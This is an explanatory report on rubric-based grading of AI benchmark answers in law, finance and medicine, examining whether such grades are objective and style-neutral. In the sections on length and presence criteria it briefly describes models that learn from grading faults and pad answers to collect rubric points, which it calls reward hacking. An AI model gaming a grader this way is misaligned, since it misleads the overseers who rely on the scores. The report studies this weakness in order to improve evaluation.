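# Rubric grading of open-ended professional work and the claim that it is objective and style-neutral

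## What rubric grading is, and the claim made for it

Rubric grading is a method for assessing open-ended work such as an essay, a diagnosis or a legal memo. The grader works through an explicit list of criteria, decides whether the work meets each one, and adds up the points. The full list for one task is the rubric, and each line is a criterion, though some papers also call a single line a "rubric". The method comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that rubrics are used there to turn implicit judgements of quality into criteria that graders can apply in a repeatable way.

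Makers of AI benchmarks have since adopted the method. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems, and many newer ones in law, finance, medicine and consulting require long written answers instead of a letter or a number. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Experts usually write the criteria, and a language model, called a judge, usually does the grading, because paying doctors or lawyers to read every answer from every new model would cost too much. Developers have also begun to use rubric scores as rewards in training, so models can learn from faults in the grading.

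Several makers of these benchmarks describe the resulting grades as objective, and one prominent paper adds that they are neutral as to style.

### A question without an answer key

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of law and finance questions, includes the following case. A New Hampshire lawyer has a client whose house a police officer searched without a warrant. The client recorded the officer on a smartphone, and the officer arrested him in his own driveway for recording without permission. Because the video has sound, the client now faces an indictment for felony wiretapping. The lawyer wants to know the best pretrial strategy for fighting the charge.

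One competent lawyer might argue that the First Amendment protects people who record the police in public. Another might attack the indictment for failing to allege the mental state that the statute requires. A more cautious lawyer might suggest talking to the prosecutor before filing anything. A lawyer can combine these arguments, support them with different precedents, and set them out in one page or in ten. An answer key works when a question has one or a few right answers, but here nobody could list every acceptable answer in advance. A grader who compared each answer with a single model answer would mark down good lawyers for taking a different approach.

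The result in court can't serve as an answer key for grading a legal brief. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUDGMENTBENCH* that a strong brief may fail because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, while a weak one may win because the law clearly favours that side. Early legal benchmarks largely avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions or tasks with fixed labels. Yang and colleagues say these benchmarks treated the recovery of a predefined answer as a proxy for quality.

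### Three ways to grade it

The simplest method is an overall score. The grader reads the answer and gives it one mark, say from 1 to 10. The grader may also use a checklist as guidance and still give a single mark. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, contrasts an earlier scheme of this kind with its own yes/no verdicts. The weakness of an overall score is that nothing fixes what each number means, so two graders who think equally well of the New Hampshire memo may give it a 6 and an 8.

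In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one instead of scoring each on a scale. Many such choices can be combined into a ranking. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, uses pairwise comparisons. However, the choice alone doesn't include the grader's reasons or show whether both answers were poor, and the order in which the answers appear can sway the grader.

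In overall scoring and pairwise comparison, the grader makes a holistic judgement, giving one grade or preference without separate verdicts on stated criteria. With a rubric, the grader answers yes or no for each criterion, and the score is calculated from those answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compare the three methods in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* and note that a rubric avoids two problems because it needs neither a rival answer, whose position might affect the judgement, nor a numerical scale. A rubric also shows where an answer lost points.

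The drawback of rubric grading is that experts must decide what quality consists of before they have seen the answers. Yang and colleagues think that comparing answers may better preserve the parts of expertise that are hard to list beforehand, such as strategic judgement and persuasive force, but that comparisons are harder to audit afterwards. They also think benchmark makers rarely justify their choice between the two methods.

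### How PRBench builds a rubric

PRBench is a good example because its makers published both the tasks and the rules for writing criteria. Scale AI, an American company, released it in November 2025, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published a version in its conference proceedings in July 2026 (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law, and 19,356 criteria. Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write them. The legal professionals held a law degree, and the finance professionals held a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. The company asked for questions that they or their clients would care about, and discouraged exam-like questions.

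Each rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, with a median of 16 in finance and 17 in law. The expert first assigns each criterion to one of six levels of importance, then picks a whole-number weight within that level's range. Across all levels, weights run from −10 to +10, excluding zero. Akyürek and colleagues intend this order to make the weights less noisy. A negative weight marks something a good answer should not contain. The table lists the levels, with paraphrased examples from the New Hampshire rubric.

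| Level | Weights | Example: the answer ... |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision |
| Important | +4 to +7 | notes that New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from that of Massachusetts |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | suggests putting the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss |
| Slightly detrimental | −3 to −1 | (no example in this rubric) |
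| Detrimental | −7 to −4 | mentions *State v. Gerring* |
| Critically detrimental | −10 to −8 | mentions pretrial motions or defences such as suppression of evidence or the right to a speedy trial |

A second expert reviews the task, and software checks whether the criteria follow the rules. Finally, an independent expert marks each criterion as justified or not. These experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria. To score a model's response, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available.

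The experts had to follow five rules. Each criterion must be correct and precise. The criteria must not overlap, so that an answer does not lose points twice for one mistake, and together they must cover everything a perfect answer would contain. Each must be atomic, meaning it tests exactly one thing. Each must be objective, by which Akyürek and colleagues mean that it is either true or false and most readers would agree which. Each must also be self-contained, with all the information the grader needs.

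Atomic criteria, which each test one thing, avoid the problem of grading half-right answers. Outlier's *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, a guide that leads into a course made with Scale AI, gives the example of a criterion that the response "identifies the correct answer and explains the reasoning". If the answer is right but the explanation is missing, neither yes nor no is a fair verdict, so the criterion should be split in two.

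A self-contained criterion includes the facts a grader needs to apply it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which shares several authors with PRBench, rejects the criterion "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and accepts "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa", which a grader can apply without knowing any geography. Similarly, the rubric for a PRBench finance task about a bank's liquidity under stress gives the formula for the liquidity ratio, high-quality liquid assets divided by 30-day stressed net cash outflows, instead of only requiring a correct definition. A grader who has never worked in a bank can look for that formula in the answer.

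This means experts apply their knowledge when the criteria are written rather than when answers are graded. In *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research tasks from the Chinese company Tencent, experts verified each fact against authoritative sources and wrote it into the criterion so that the judge would not need to search the web. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) goes further by showing the judge only the answer and one criterion at a time, without the original question. This can work only if the criteria are self-contained, and it assumes their writers got the facts right.

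PRBench's own sample tasks show that these rules are hard to follow. In the finance rubric, one 10-point criterion requires the answer to state all four steps of a response plan, so an answer with three of them earns nothing on that criterion, even though criteria are supposed to be atomic. In the New Hampshire rubric, at least four criteria depend on the officer's lack of any reasonable expectation that the conversation was private. An answer that overlooks this point loses credit several times, which the rule against overlap was meant to prevent. Two printed samples out of 1,100 tasks are too few to show how common such lapses are, though Scale AI presumably did not pick its worst tasks as samples.

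Some benchmark makers doubt that strict atomicity, with one fact per criterion, is desirable. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial AI agents, also requires an objective decision procedure and excludes phrases such as "the analysis is deep and thorough". But it does not split everything into single facts, because in complex financial tasks that would produce rubrics of more than a thousand items. It instead allows graded criteria, such as 0 to 4 points according to how many of four named risk measures an answer lists. Its rubrics have 38 to 49 criteria.

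Specific criteria are also in tension with the open-endedness that ruled out an answer key. They are easy to check, but the more specific they are, the more the rubric resembles an answer key. An answer that makes the First Amendment argument well from other precedents still loses the 10 points for *Glik v. Cunniffe*. Wang and colleagues deal with this by keeping criteria tied to particular examples optional unless the question demands them. The rubric's negative criteria raise a similar doubt. A judge can see immediately whether an answer mentions suppression of evidence, but two defence lawyers might well disagree about whether mentioning it is a grave fault in a case that began with a search without a warrant.

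### The claim

In their review of earlier work, Akyürek and colleagues write that objective, self-contained criteria give grading the "objectivity and style-neutrality" that knowledge or reasoning tasks require. They are describing rubric-based evaluation in general, not only their own benchmark. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also present the framework behind *Xpertbench*, a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks from the Chinese company ByteDance, as a way to secure objectivity and reproducibility. They require criteria that a grader can label true or false without ambiguity.

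If the criteria obey the five rules, they are objective almost by definition, because the rules call a criterion objective when most readers agree on whether the work meets it. Whether the criteria do obey the rules remains open. The claim of style-neutrality rests on an inference that a grader looking for a particular fact will pay no attention to the prose around it. This does not follow from the rules, which do not mention style.

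The November 2025 paper does not test that inference. It gives the claim about style as a reason for using rubrics but offers no evidence for it. Neither its main text nor its appendices report an experiment in which someone rewrites an answer in a different style and grades it again. Akyürek and colleagues plot scores against answer length, but the plot compares different models and does not isolate style. An appendix also discusses how the phrasing of a criterion can shift a score, but this concerns the wording of the rubric rather than the answer.

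The authors also have a commercial interest in the claim. They work for Scale AI, which sells expert-written data to AI developers and benefits if people believe that expert-written criteria make grading objective. ByteDance is in a similar position. The experts behind *Xpertbench* came through its platform Xpert, a service with about 3,000 experts that offers training data and evaluation. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to want tests from people who don't sell rubrics.

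### What would have to be true

The claim runs together three questions that need different evidence, and a rubric could pass on one and fail on another.

Do graders agree on each criterion? Counting how often they agree is not enough, because two graders who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Researchers therefore use kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

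A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose an expert and a judge each grade the same 100 criteria, and each says "met" about 82 times. They would agree on about 70 by chance. If they agree on 85, that is 15 more than chance out of a possible 30, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5. If each had said "met" only half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.7. Even a high agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

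Agreement between graders on numerical total scores is usually measured with the intraclass correlation (ICC). This is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from who graded them. If differences between memos account for a variance of 64 and differences between graders for 36, the ICC is 64 / (64 + 36) = 0.64. The ICC depends on the memos as well as the graders. If the memos were so alike that their differences contributed a variance of only 9, the same graders would have an ICC of 9 / (9 + 36) = 0.20.

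Grading is style-neutral if changing only an answer's style leaves its score unchanged. Style here means wording, tone, layout and padding, as distinct from what the answer asserts, computes or recommends. Under style-neutral grading, the New Hampshire memo would earn the same score after an editor made it warmer, put it into bullet points or filled it with pleasantries, as long as the legal content stayed the same. High agreement between graders does not show that grading is style-neutral, because the same polish may sway them all.

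Some rubrics deliberately score style. The dimensions in *Xpertbench* include linguistic quality and formatting, and Outlier gives "The response uses bullet points or a numbered list" as an example of a specific criterion. PRBench has no separate category for prose or layout, but it lists "major structural flaws" among the faults that justify a negative weight. When a criterion explicitly rewards a format, changing the format should change the score, so the claim of style-neutrality can apply only to aspects of style that no criterion mentions.

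A rubric score may be objective and style-neutral without tracking what professionals value. Every grader might agree that a memo cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, however it is worded, while the rubric omits the thing a senior partner would notice first. Yang and colleagues warn that rubrics may miss features that experienced evaluators recognise but find difficult to list. PRBench's reviewers judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, which doesn't establish whether a lawyer would rather file the memo with the higher total.

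## The reasoning: how explicit criteria could keep style out of the score

Akyürek and colleagues do not explain why a grader checking for particular facts should ignore the prose around them, but the design of rubric grading suggests an argument. If certain assumptions hold, four features of the design each remove one way that good writing could raise a grade.

### An example: when to sell a house

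Suppose a homeowner in the United States moved out of her house at the end of August 2024, after owning and living in it for several years. She is thinking of selling in October 2026 or January 2027 and asks an AI system when she should sell to avoid tax on her gain.

US tax law lets a seller exclude up to $250,000 of gain on a main home, or $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly. The seller must have owned the home and lived in it for at least 24 months of the previous five years, according to *Publication 523*, the IRS's guide to home sales. Those months can fall anywhere in the five years, so she does not have to be living there when she sells. The five years end on the date of the sale, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 701, Sale of your home*. If she sells at the end of August 2027, they begin at the end of August 2022 and include exactly two years of residence. Both of her proposed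 dates are early enough.

A tax expert might write this rubric for the question:

| The answer ... | Weight |
|---|---|
| states that she must have owned and lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale | +10 |
| gives about the end of August 2027 as the last date to sell | +8 |
| says that October 2026 and January 2027 both qualify | +5 |
| says that the first date falls in tax year 2026 and the second in tax year 2027 | +2 |
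| says that she must be living in the house when she sells it | −8 |

### How each feature is supposed to work

A grader who doesn't know the tax rule has to decide whether to believe the answer, and confident prose may influence that decision. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) says that without a rubric, "grading turns back into answering". A self-contained criterion states the rule, so the grader only has to check whether it appears in the answer. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia benchmark with tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, likens this check to textual entailment, a standard language-processing task in which a program decides whether one text implies another. Its judge sees the answer and one criterion, without the original question, and replies yes or no.

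This step assumes the criterion is correct. The August 2027 deadline is right for most sellers in this position, but the IRS lets people on certain military or government postings suspend the five-year period for up to ten years. If the homeowner were a naval officer, an answer giving her a later deadline could be right and still lose 8 points. The step also assumes a grader can easily tell whether an answer meets the criterion. The grader has to match meaning rather than words, and so must decide whether "you have until late summer 2027" gives the deadline. Clear writing makes a fact easier to find, so even a careful grader may give a clear answer some advantage over a muddled one with the same content.

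Atomic criteria help prevent the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression of one quality to raise the marks for others. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. If a criterion asked whether the answer "explains the tax rules accurately and helpfully", a grader who found the answer helpful might overlook an inaccuracy. This is less likely when each criterion tests one fact.

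For this to work, the grader must also reach each verdict independently. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, describe running a judge on either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. They treat the first as their main method, citing earlier work that recommends it as protection against halo. A rubric with 17 criteria then requires 17 requests, although they note that the cost rises much less than the number of requests.

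Some evidence suggests that separate requests reduce the problem but don't solve it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. When a model scored several qualities of an essay in one request, the scores reflected a common impression, and using a separate request for each quality halved this halo. The models rated broad qualities of writing on a scale, so the effect may be smaller for a yes/no criterion about a tax deadline. Separate requests prevent one verdict from influencing the next, but it is unsurprising that some halo remained, because the judge reads the same prose every time and that prose can influence each verdict directly.

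The yes/no verdict is meant to remove the leeway a numerical scale gives the grader. Sunkavalli found that models whose scores correlated about equally well with human scores could differ in severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. With that much leeway, a pleasant style could easily push a score up.

The grader still has to decide what is enough for a "yes". In the example, "Before September 2027" surely gives the deadline, but "about three years after you moved out" is less certain, and a grader who likes the answer may be more generous. Style can therefore matter in borderline cases, and its effect depends on how many there are. A yes/no verdict also gives no credit to an answer that partly meets a criterion, such as one that discusses only one of the two dates in the third criterion.

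Some designers keep a scale for this reason. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) has the judge distinguish five levels of coverage, from superficial mention to near-ideal treatment, and instructs it not to reward length, headings, confident wording or polish by themselves. This warning makes sense because the criteria alone don't determine which level the judge chooses.

Finally, grading one answer at a time avoids the position effects of pairwise comparison. This assumes that the grader applies the same standard to every answer, which fixed criteria are supposed to ensure. Order may still matter in other ways. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the verdict options they show the judge, because a language model may favour an option for its place in the list. Grading answers separately can also hide wordiness. Someone comparing two answers with the same facts can see that one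 takes three pages to say what the other says in a paragraph, but someone with a single answer and a checklist has little reason to notice.

If all these assumptions hold, the answer affects the score only through the list of verdicts, and each verdict depends only on what the answer conveys. Changing the wording without changing the content therefore cannot change the score. The logic is sound, but experiments have to test whether real judges satisfy the assumptions. The conclusion also doesn't cover changes in wording that alter the content, even slightly.

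### Calculating the score

As a formula, PRBench's score is the following fraction, which HealthBench and *FinProBench* also use:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, including negative weights) / (sum of all positive weights)

In the example, the positive weights add up to 25. Suppose a plain answer states the two-of-five-years rule, gives the August 2027 deadline and says both proposed dates qualify. It earns 10 + 8 + 5 = 23 points, so its score is 23/25 = 0.92. If an editor then adds headings and a friendly introduction without changing the facts, the answer meets the same criteria and still scores 0.92.

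Another answer, equally polished, states the rule, says that both dates qualify and mentions the tax years, but it leaves out the deadline and wrongly tells the homeowner that she must be living in the house when she sells. It earns 10 + 5 + 2 − 8 = 9 points, for a score of 0.36. A reader who didn't know the rule might prefer this answer to the plain one and might move back into the house for no reason. Rubric grading works here as its makers hope, but only because the expert foresaw the error and gave it a large negative weight.

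The fraction can be negative. An answer that made the error and met no other criterion would score −8/25 = −0.32. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises negative scores to 0, so this harmful answer would score the same as a blank one. Akyürek and colleagues apply the floor only to a model's average over all tasks, so a harmful answer to one question still lowers the model's result.

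### Why longer answers can score more

Now suppose the editor pads the plain answer with a long passage about paperwork, which happens to include the fact that an October 2026 sale belongs to tax year 2026 and a January 2027 sale to tax year 2027. The judge correctly finds that the answer now meets the fourth criterion, and the score rises from 0.92 to 1.00.

The extra points came from a habit of writing at length, which most people would call a matter of style. The homeowner didn't ask about tax years, and the editor wasn't trying to tell her about them. On a strict definition of style, though, the padding changed the content, because it asserted something new. Padding that only repeats earlier statements would gain nothing from a perfect judge.

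Simple arithmetic shows why the habit pays. If each additional claim has a probability p of meeting a particular unmet criterion, and the claims are independent, the probability that at least one of n claims meets it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, ten extra claims have a 40% chance of meeting the criterion, and twenty have a 64% chance. The fourth criterion is worth 2/25 = 0.08 of the score, so twenty claims add about 0.05 on average. If a rubric has many unmet criteria, extra claims have more chances to score. Treating the claims as independent is a simplification, because a writer will usually make the most relevant points first, so later claims should be less likely to succeed. But a model that has learned what experts tend to put in rubrics could succeed more than one time in twenty.

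The effect of length seems modest, at least for one strong model. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on ProfBench at three verbosity settings. Compared with medium, the low setting made its answers 31% shorter and reduced its score from 65.2 to 62.2, while the high setting made them 32% longer and raised the score to 66.3. They concluded that length has a minimal influence. Length alone doesn't guarantee a good score, since the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote more than twice as much as OpenAI's o3 but scored 50.1 to o3's 61.4.

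Between the low and high settings, GPT-5's success rate rose from 60.9% to 66.0% on criteria about retrieving information and from 60.4% to 62.1% on style criteria. The second increase is well within the variation between runs. This is roughly what one would expect if longer answers scored higher because they covered more ground. However, the settings changed content and length together, so the results don't rule out a judge biased toward long answers.

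A judge's bias toward long answers is a separate problem from a rubric that rewards them. A researcher can detect the bias by adding sentences that have no bearing on any criterion and seeing whether the verdicts change. The remedy for bias is a better judge or better instructions, such as the warning in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. That warning would not help with the padded answer in the example, which does meet the fourth criterion. Even a perfect judge would give that answer 1.00, so the remedy there has to change the rubric or the formula.

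One such change is to charge for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a language model tested with HealthBench, describes a correction introduced for a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

Length is measured in characters, and c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions. The correction can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and had an adjusted score of 25.25 out of 100, while GPT-5.6-sol's averaged about 1,700 characters and had an adjusted score of 41.21. Reversing the correction gives about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6-sol, so the adjustment turned a slight lead for KMed-31B into a 16-point deficit.

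The result depends heavily on c. If the homeowner's plain answer had 2,000 characters and the padded one 4,000, the padded answer would score 0.94 with the smaller value of c and 0.84 with the larger, so padding would raise the score only with the smaller value. The correction also deducts as much for a useful warning as for an empty pleasantry of the same length, and it adds points to any answer under 2,000 characters, including a wrong one.

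### Presence and absence criteria

The underlying reason longer answers can score higher is that most rubrics have far more criteria for what an answer should contain than for what it should leave out. Presence criteria reward an answer for including something, such as the August 2027 deadline, while absence criteria check that it leaves something out, such as a false or irrelevant statement. If the judge applies them correctly, adding text can only raise the score on presence criteria and only lower it on absence criteria. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that presence criteria make up about 90% of those in RubricHub, a training dataset. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more presence criteria but not more absence criteria.

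A criterion with a negative weight serves the same purpose as an absence criterion, although it is worded to check whether something bad is present. This can confuse a judge, which has to mark the criterion "met" when the response has done something wrong. *RubricHub* (2026) therefore instructs the judge to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good.

The wording of a criterion also affects the score. If the expert replaced the −8 criterion with "does not say that she must be living in the house", worth +8, the maximum would rise to 33 points. The polished answer with the error would then score 17/33 = 0.52 instead of 0.36, and a blank page would score 8/33 = 0.24 for avoiding the error. Akyürek and colleagues offer a second formula that gives the same score for either wording. It subtracts the lowest possible total from the numerator and the denominator. They use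 it to compare models within categories of criteria, some of which contain only negative criteria for a given task, but keep the ordinary formula for overall scores.

Neither formula penalises an error the expert did not anticipate. Suppose the plain answer also tells the homeowner, who is single, that she can exclude $500,000 of gain. The correct limit is $250,000, so if her gain were $400,000, she would unexpectedly owe tax on $150,000. The answer would still score 0.92 because no criterion mentions the limit.

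Negative criteria can make padding risky, but they penalize only the errors they name. Suppose each extra claim has a 1% chance of containing the −8 error as well as its 5% chance of meeting the fourth criterion. With ten extra claims, the expected loss is about 0.03, roughly the same as the expected gain. With twenty, the loss is slightly larger. If the expert had left out the negative criterion, extra claims would have carried no penalty.

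An expert can write criteria that check for the absence of specific errors, but these miss errors the expert did not foresee. A general criterion such as "makes no false statement about tax" would cover those errors, but it is not self-contained, because a judge would need to know tax law to apply it. Relying on the judge's own knowledge brings back the risk that confident prose will be persuasive.

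Ryu and colleagues accept that risk in their alternative score. They describe the usual rubric score as a measure of recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, and they combine it with precision, the share of the answer that is worth having. Their method divides the answer into units of about a sentence, ignoring greetings, headings and transitions. Precision is the fraction of these units that are both necessary and factually correct. When the two measures count equally, the combined score is:

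2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the homeowner's plain answer has three sentences, all correct and necessary, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.92, for a combined score of 0.96. If the padded answer has twenty sentences and only four are necessary, its recall is 1, but the padding lowers its precision to 0.2 and its combined score to 0.33. But a judge must decide whether each sentence is necessary and, without a written fact to compare it with, whether it is true. Ryu and colleagues found that the judges they considered for training agreed only moderately with stronger models about necessity, and more closely about factual correctness.

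### Criteria about style

In ProfBench, criteria that test style make up 3.0% of the total, compared with 62.9% for reasoning and 34.1% for extracting information. Wang and colleagues give two examples of style criteria. One requires an answer to round all stock prices and equity values to two decimal places, which anyone can check. The other requires it to "present findings clearly to allow for effective use", which two graders could easily judge differently. A criterion like the second lets graders score on general impression, which a rubric is supposed to prevent.

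A rubric can reasonably reward style when the task calls for it. One ProfBench task asks for an investment memo that is mostly text, with few tables and bullet points, so an answer made up of bullet points has failed to do what the client wanted. A style criterion becomes a problem when it has no clear boundary. *RubricHub* uses "Is overly verbose" as a sample negative criterion, which leaves the judge to decide what counts as overly verbose. "Is longer than 500 words" would be objective, but it would penalize a 510-word answer in which every sentence was useful.

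Judges can be less accurate on style criteria than on others. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade ProfBench answers with a one-word verdict and measured its agreement with human experts using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. It scored 65.8 out of 100 on style criteria and 79.8 on extraction criteria. Letting a judge reason before answering often improved agreement, perhaps because checking the rounding of every price in a report takes many steps.

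A 3% share is nearly negligible for those criteria alone, but it depends on how the benchmark classifies its criteria. PRBench has no style category, yet its finance rubrics have one for "process transparency and auditability", which Akyürek and colleagues define as showing formulas, reasoning steps or supporting data so that another professional can review the work. An answer that reaches the right figure without showing the calculation may lose points there. An auditor would call the missing steps substance, while a client who only wanted the figure might call them presentation. Another PRBench category includes whether the answer suits an expert or a layperson, which often depends mainly on tone and vocabulary.

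### Expert judgement at an earlier stage

Even if the yes/no verdicts are objective and every grader agrees on them, the ranking of answers can still depend on a subjective choice of weights. In the example, an expert assigned a weight of −8 to telling the homeowner to live in the house, which PRBench would class as critically detrimental. A cautious answer that only states the two-of-five-years rule and suggests consulting an accountant scores 10/25 = 0.40, just above the 0.36 of the polished answer with the error. If the expert had considered the error merely detrimental, with a weight of −4, the polished answer would have scored 13/25 = 0.52 and ranked higher.

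Benchmarks also differ in how widely their weights can vary. The highest positive weight is ten times the lowest positive weight in PRBench, five times in *FinProBench* and four times in ProfBench, whose weights run from 1 to 4. None of these ratios follows from the work of a lawyer or banker.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, argue that weights are a testable claim about relative importance. They took expert-written rubrics from GDPval and from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, and had a panel of five expert personas generated by GPT-5.5 vote on whether each criterion was essential. They then compared the votes with the weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics for which they report this comparison, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The result shows that a language model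 and human experts disagreed about importance, and in some of those cases the humans may have been right.

The choice of criteria is a judgement too. The home-sale rubric leaves out the rule that a seller generally can't use the exclusion if she used it for another home in the previous two years, which the IRS lists alongside the ownership and residence tests. If the homeowner has recently sold a second house, this rule could matter more than anything in the rubric. She may also owe some tax on depreciation if she rented the house out after leaving. A good adviser would ask about both, but an AI system would get no points for doing so.

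Reviewing the criteria one by one, as PRBench's independent experts did, may not reveal such gaps or show whether the weights are in proportion. It can still improve the wording a great deal. ProfBench's reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, which also suggests that writing them takes a lot of judgement.

Moving judgement to this earlier stage does help keep style out of the score. An expert who sets the weights before reading any answers can't be swayed by the prose of a particular one, and the same weights then apply to every answer. This protection is weaker when the criteria come from comparing answers. Some automated methods turn the differences between a preferred answer and a rejected one into criteria. *FinProBench* notes that the most noticeable differences may be stylistic. If so, the preference for a certain style becomes part of the rubric,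 and even a judge who applies the rubric perfectly will enforce it.

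## Evidence from human examiners in law, medicine and education

Human examiners graded open-ended work, with and without rubrics, long before language models did. Decades of research on these examiners support the idea that explicit criteria make grades more consistent. There is weaker evidence that the criteria capture what experts mean by quality, and little of the research directly tests how style affects grades.

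### Grading without a rubric

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton found that when many judges graded the same set of student papers, more than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the personal preferences of individual readers.

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, ran a similar test with law professors. Sixteen law schools put the same one-hour question in their final contracts exams. The professor at each school supplied five answers, and every professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58, so differences between the answers accounted for 58% of the variance in grades. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, adds that the professors had no scoring guide, but counts 17 professors rather than 16.

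The average of all the professors' grades was far more reliable, at 0.96. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the reliability of the mean of k graders when a single grader has reliability r:

reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between two graders is 0.58, averaging their grades gives a reliability of 0.73, and averaging the grades of three or sixteen graders gives 0.81 or 0.96. Klein and Hart described the professors as agreeing highly, whereas Nagl cites the same 0.58 as evidence that graders disagree. Both readings are defensible, because a reliability of 0.58 is tolerable if a student's result combines many exams but poor if one professor's grade on one exam decides whether she passes.

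Averaging removes errors that differ between graders, but not preferences they share. The professors' average grade was reliable, but it correlated 0.56 with answer length and 0.25 with handwriting quality. Klein and Hart also had the answers graded by two laypeople, whose grades correlated 0.63 with the professors' average. The laypeople presumably couldn't tell good contract law from bad, so they must have been responding to something else that went along with high grades. Similarly, a benchmark's average over a thousand tasks is stable but includes any bias that affects every task.

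These correlations don't prove that length or handwriting caused the higher grades. A student who spots more legal issues needs more words to discuss them. Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, analyzed the content of 79 students' answers to a common contracts question. High grades went to students who showed legal skills, such as concentrating on the major issues and arguing both sides while pushing for a conclusion, but also to students who used legal jargon. Poor handwriting and composition errors were associated with low grades. Nagl cites more direct evidence on handwriting from a 2010 paper by Greifeneder and colleagues, *On Writing Legibly*, which concluded that legibility systematically biases how people evaluate a text.

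More recent German data show how much a grade can depend on the grader. In *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, Hufeld (2024) had 23 people grade answers to a practice exam in administrative law at the University of Munich. Each graded 10 of 15 scripts on the German scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. They had a model solution but no instructions on how to award points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average, and one script's grades ranged from 4 to 14.

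That gap exaggerates ordinary disagreement because it is between the two most extreme of 15 or 16 graders. The average standard deviation was 1.85 points, so if grades follow a normal distribution, two graders picked at random would differ by about 2 points on average. Even this is enough to change results near the pass mark. Four scripts had an average below 4, yet 27 of the 61 individual grades for them were passes. Removing a few harsh graders would not solve the problem. Some were stricter on average, but the same person might give one script its lowest grade and another its highest.

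### What a rubric changes

In *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy at the same university. Fourteen people graded the same 16 typed scripts from another administrative law exam. All the graders had a model solution, and eight also had a points scheme, which assigned points to each section of the solution and included a table for converting the total into a grade. The graders didn't know they were in two groups.

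| | Six graders without the scheme | Eight graders with the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 6.07 | 5.89 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest grade | 5.25 | 2.94 |
| Average standard deviation | 2.01 | 1.08 |
| Average gap on scripts with a mean grade below 4 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The scheme hardly changed the average grade, but it cut the spread almost in half. The effect may be even larger, since the eight graders with the scheme would normally have a wider spread than the six without it. On one weak script, the graders with the scheme all gave 2 or 3 points, while the others gave anything from 0 to 6.

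Strecker and colleagues conclude that a points scheme makes grading more objective. Their result supports this in the sense of agreement between graders, although it comes from one exam. Some of the improvement may have come from the conversion table rather than from the criteria, because the table set how good a script had to be to pass, and Hufeld's graders had plainly differed on that. The scheme gave graders considerable freedom within sections that tested legal method, whereas an AI benchmark's rubric would have required yes-or-no judgments.

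The experiment provides little evidence about style. Strecker and colleagues, unlike Klein and Hart, found no correlation between a script's length and its grade. But they did not report the correlation separately for the two groups, and 16 scripts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

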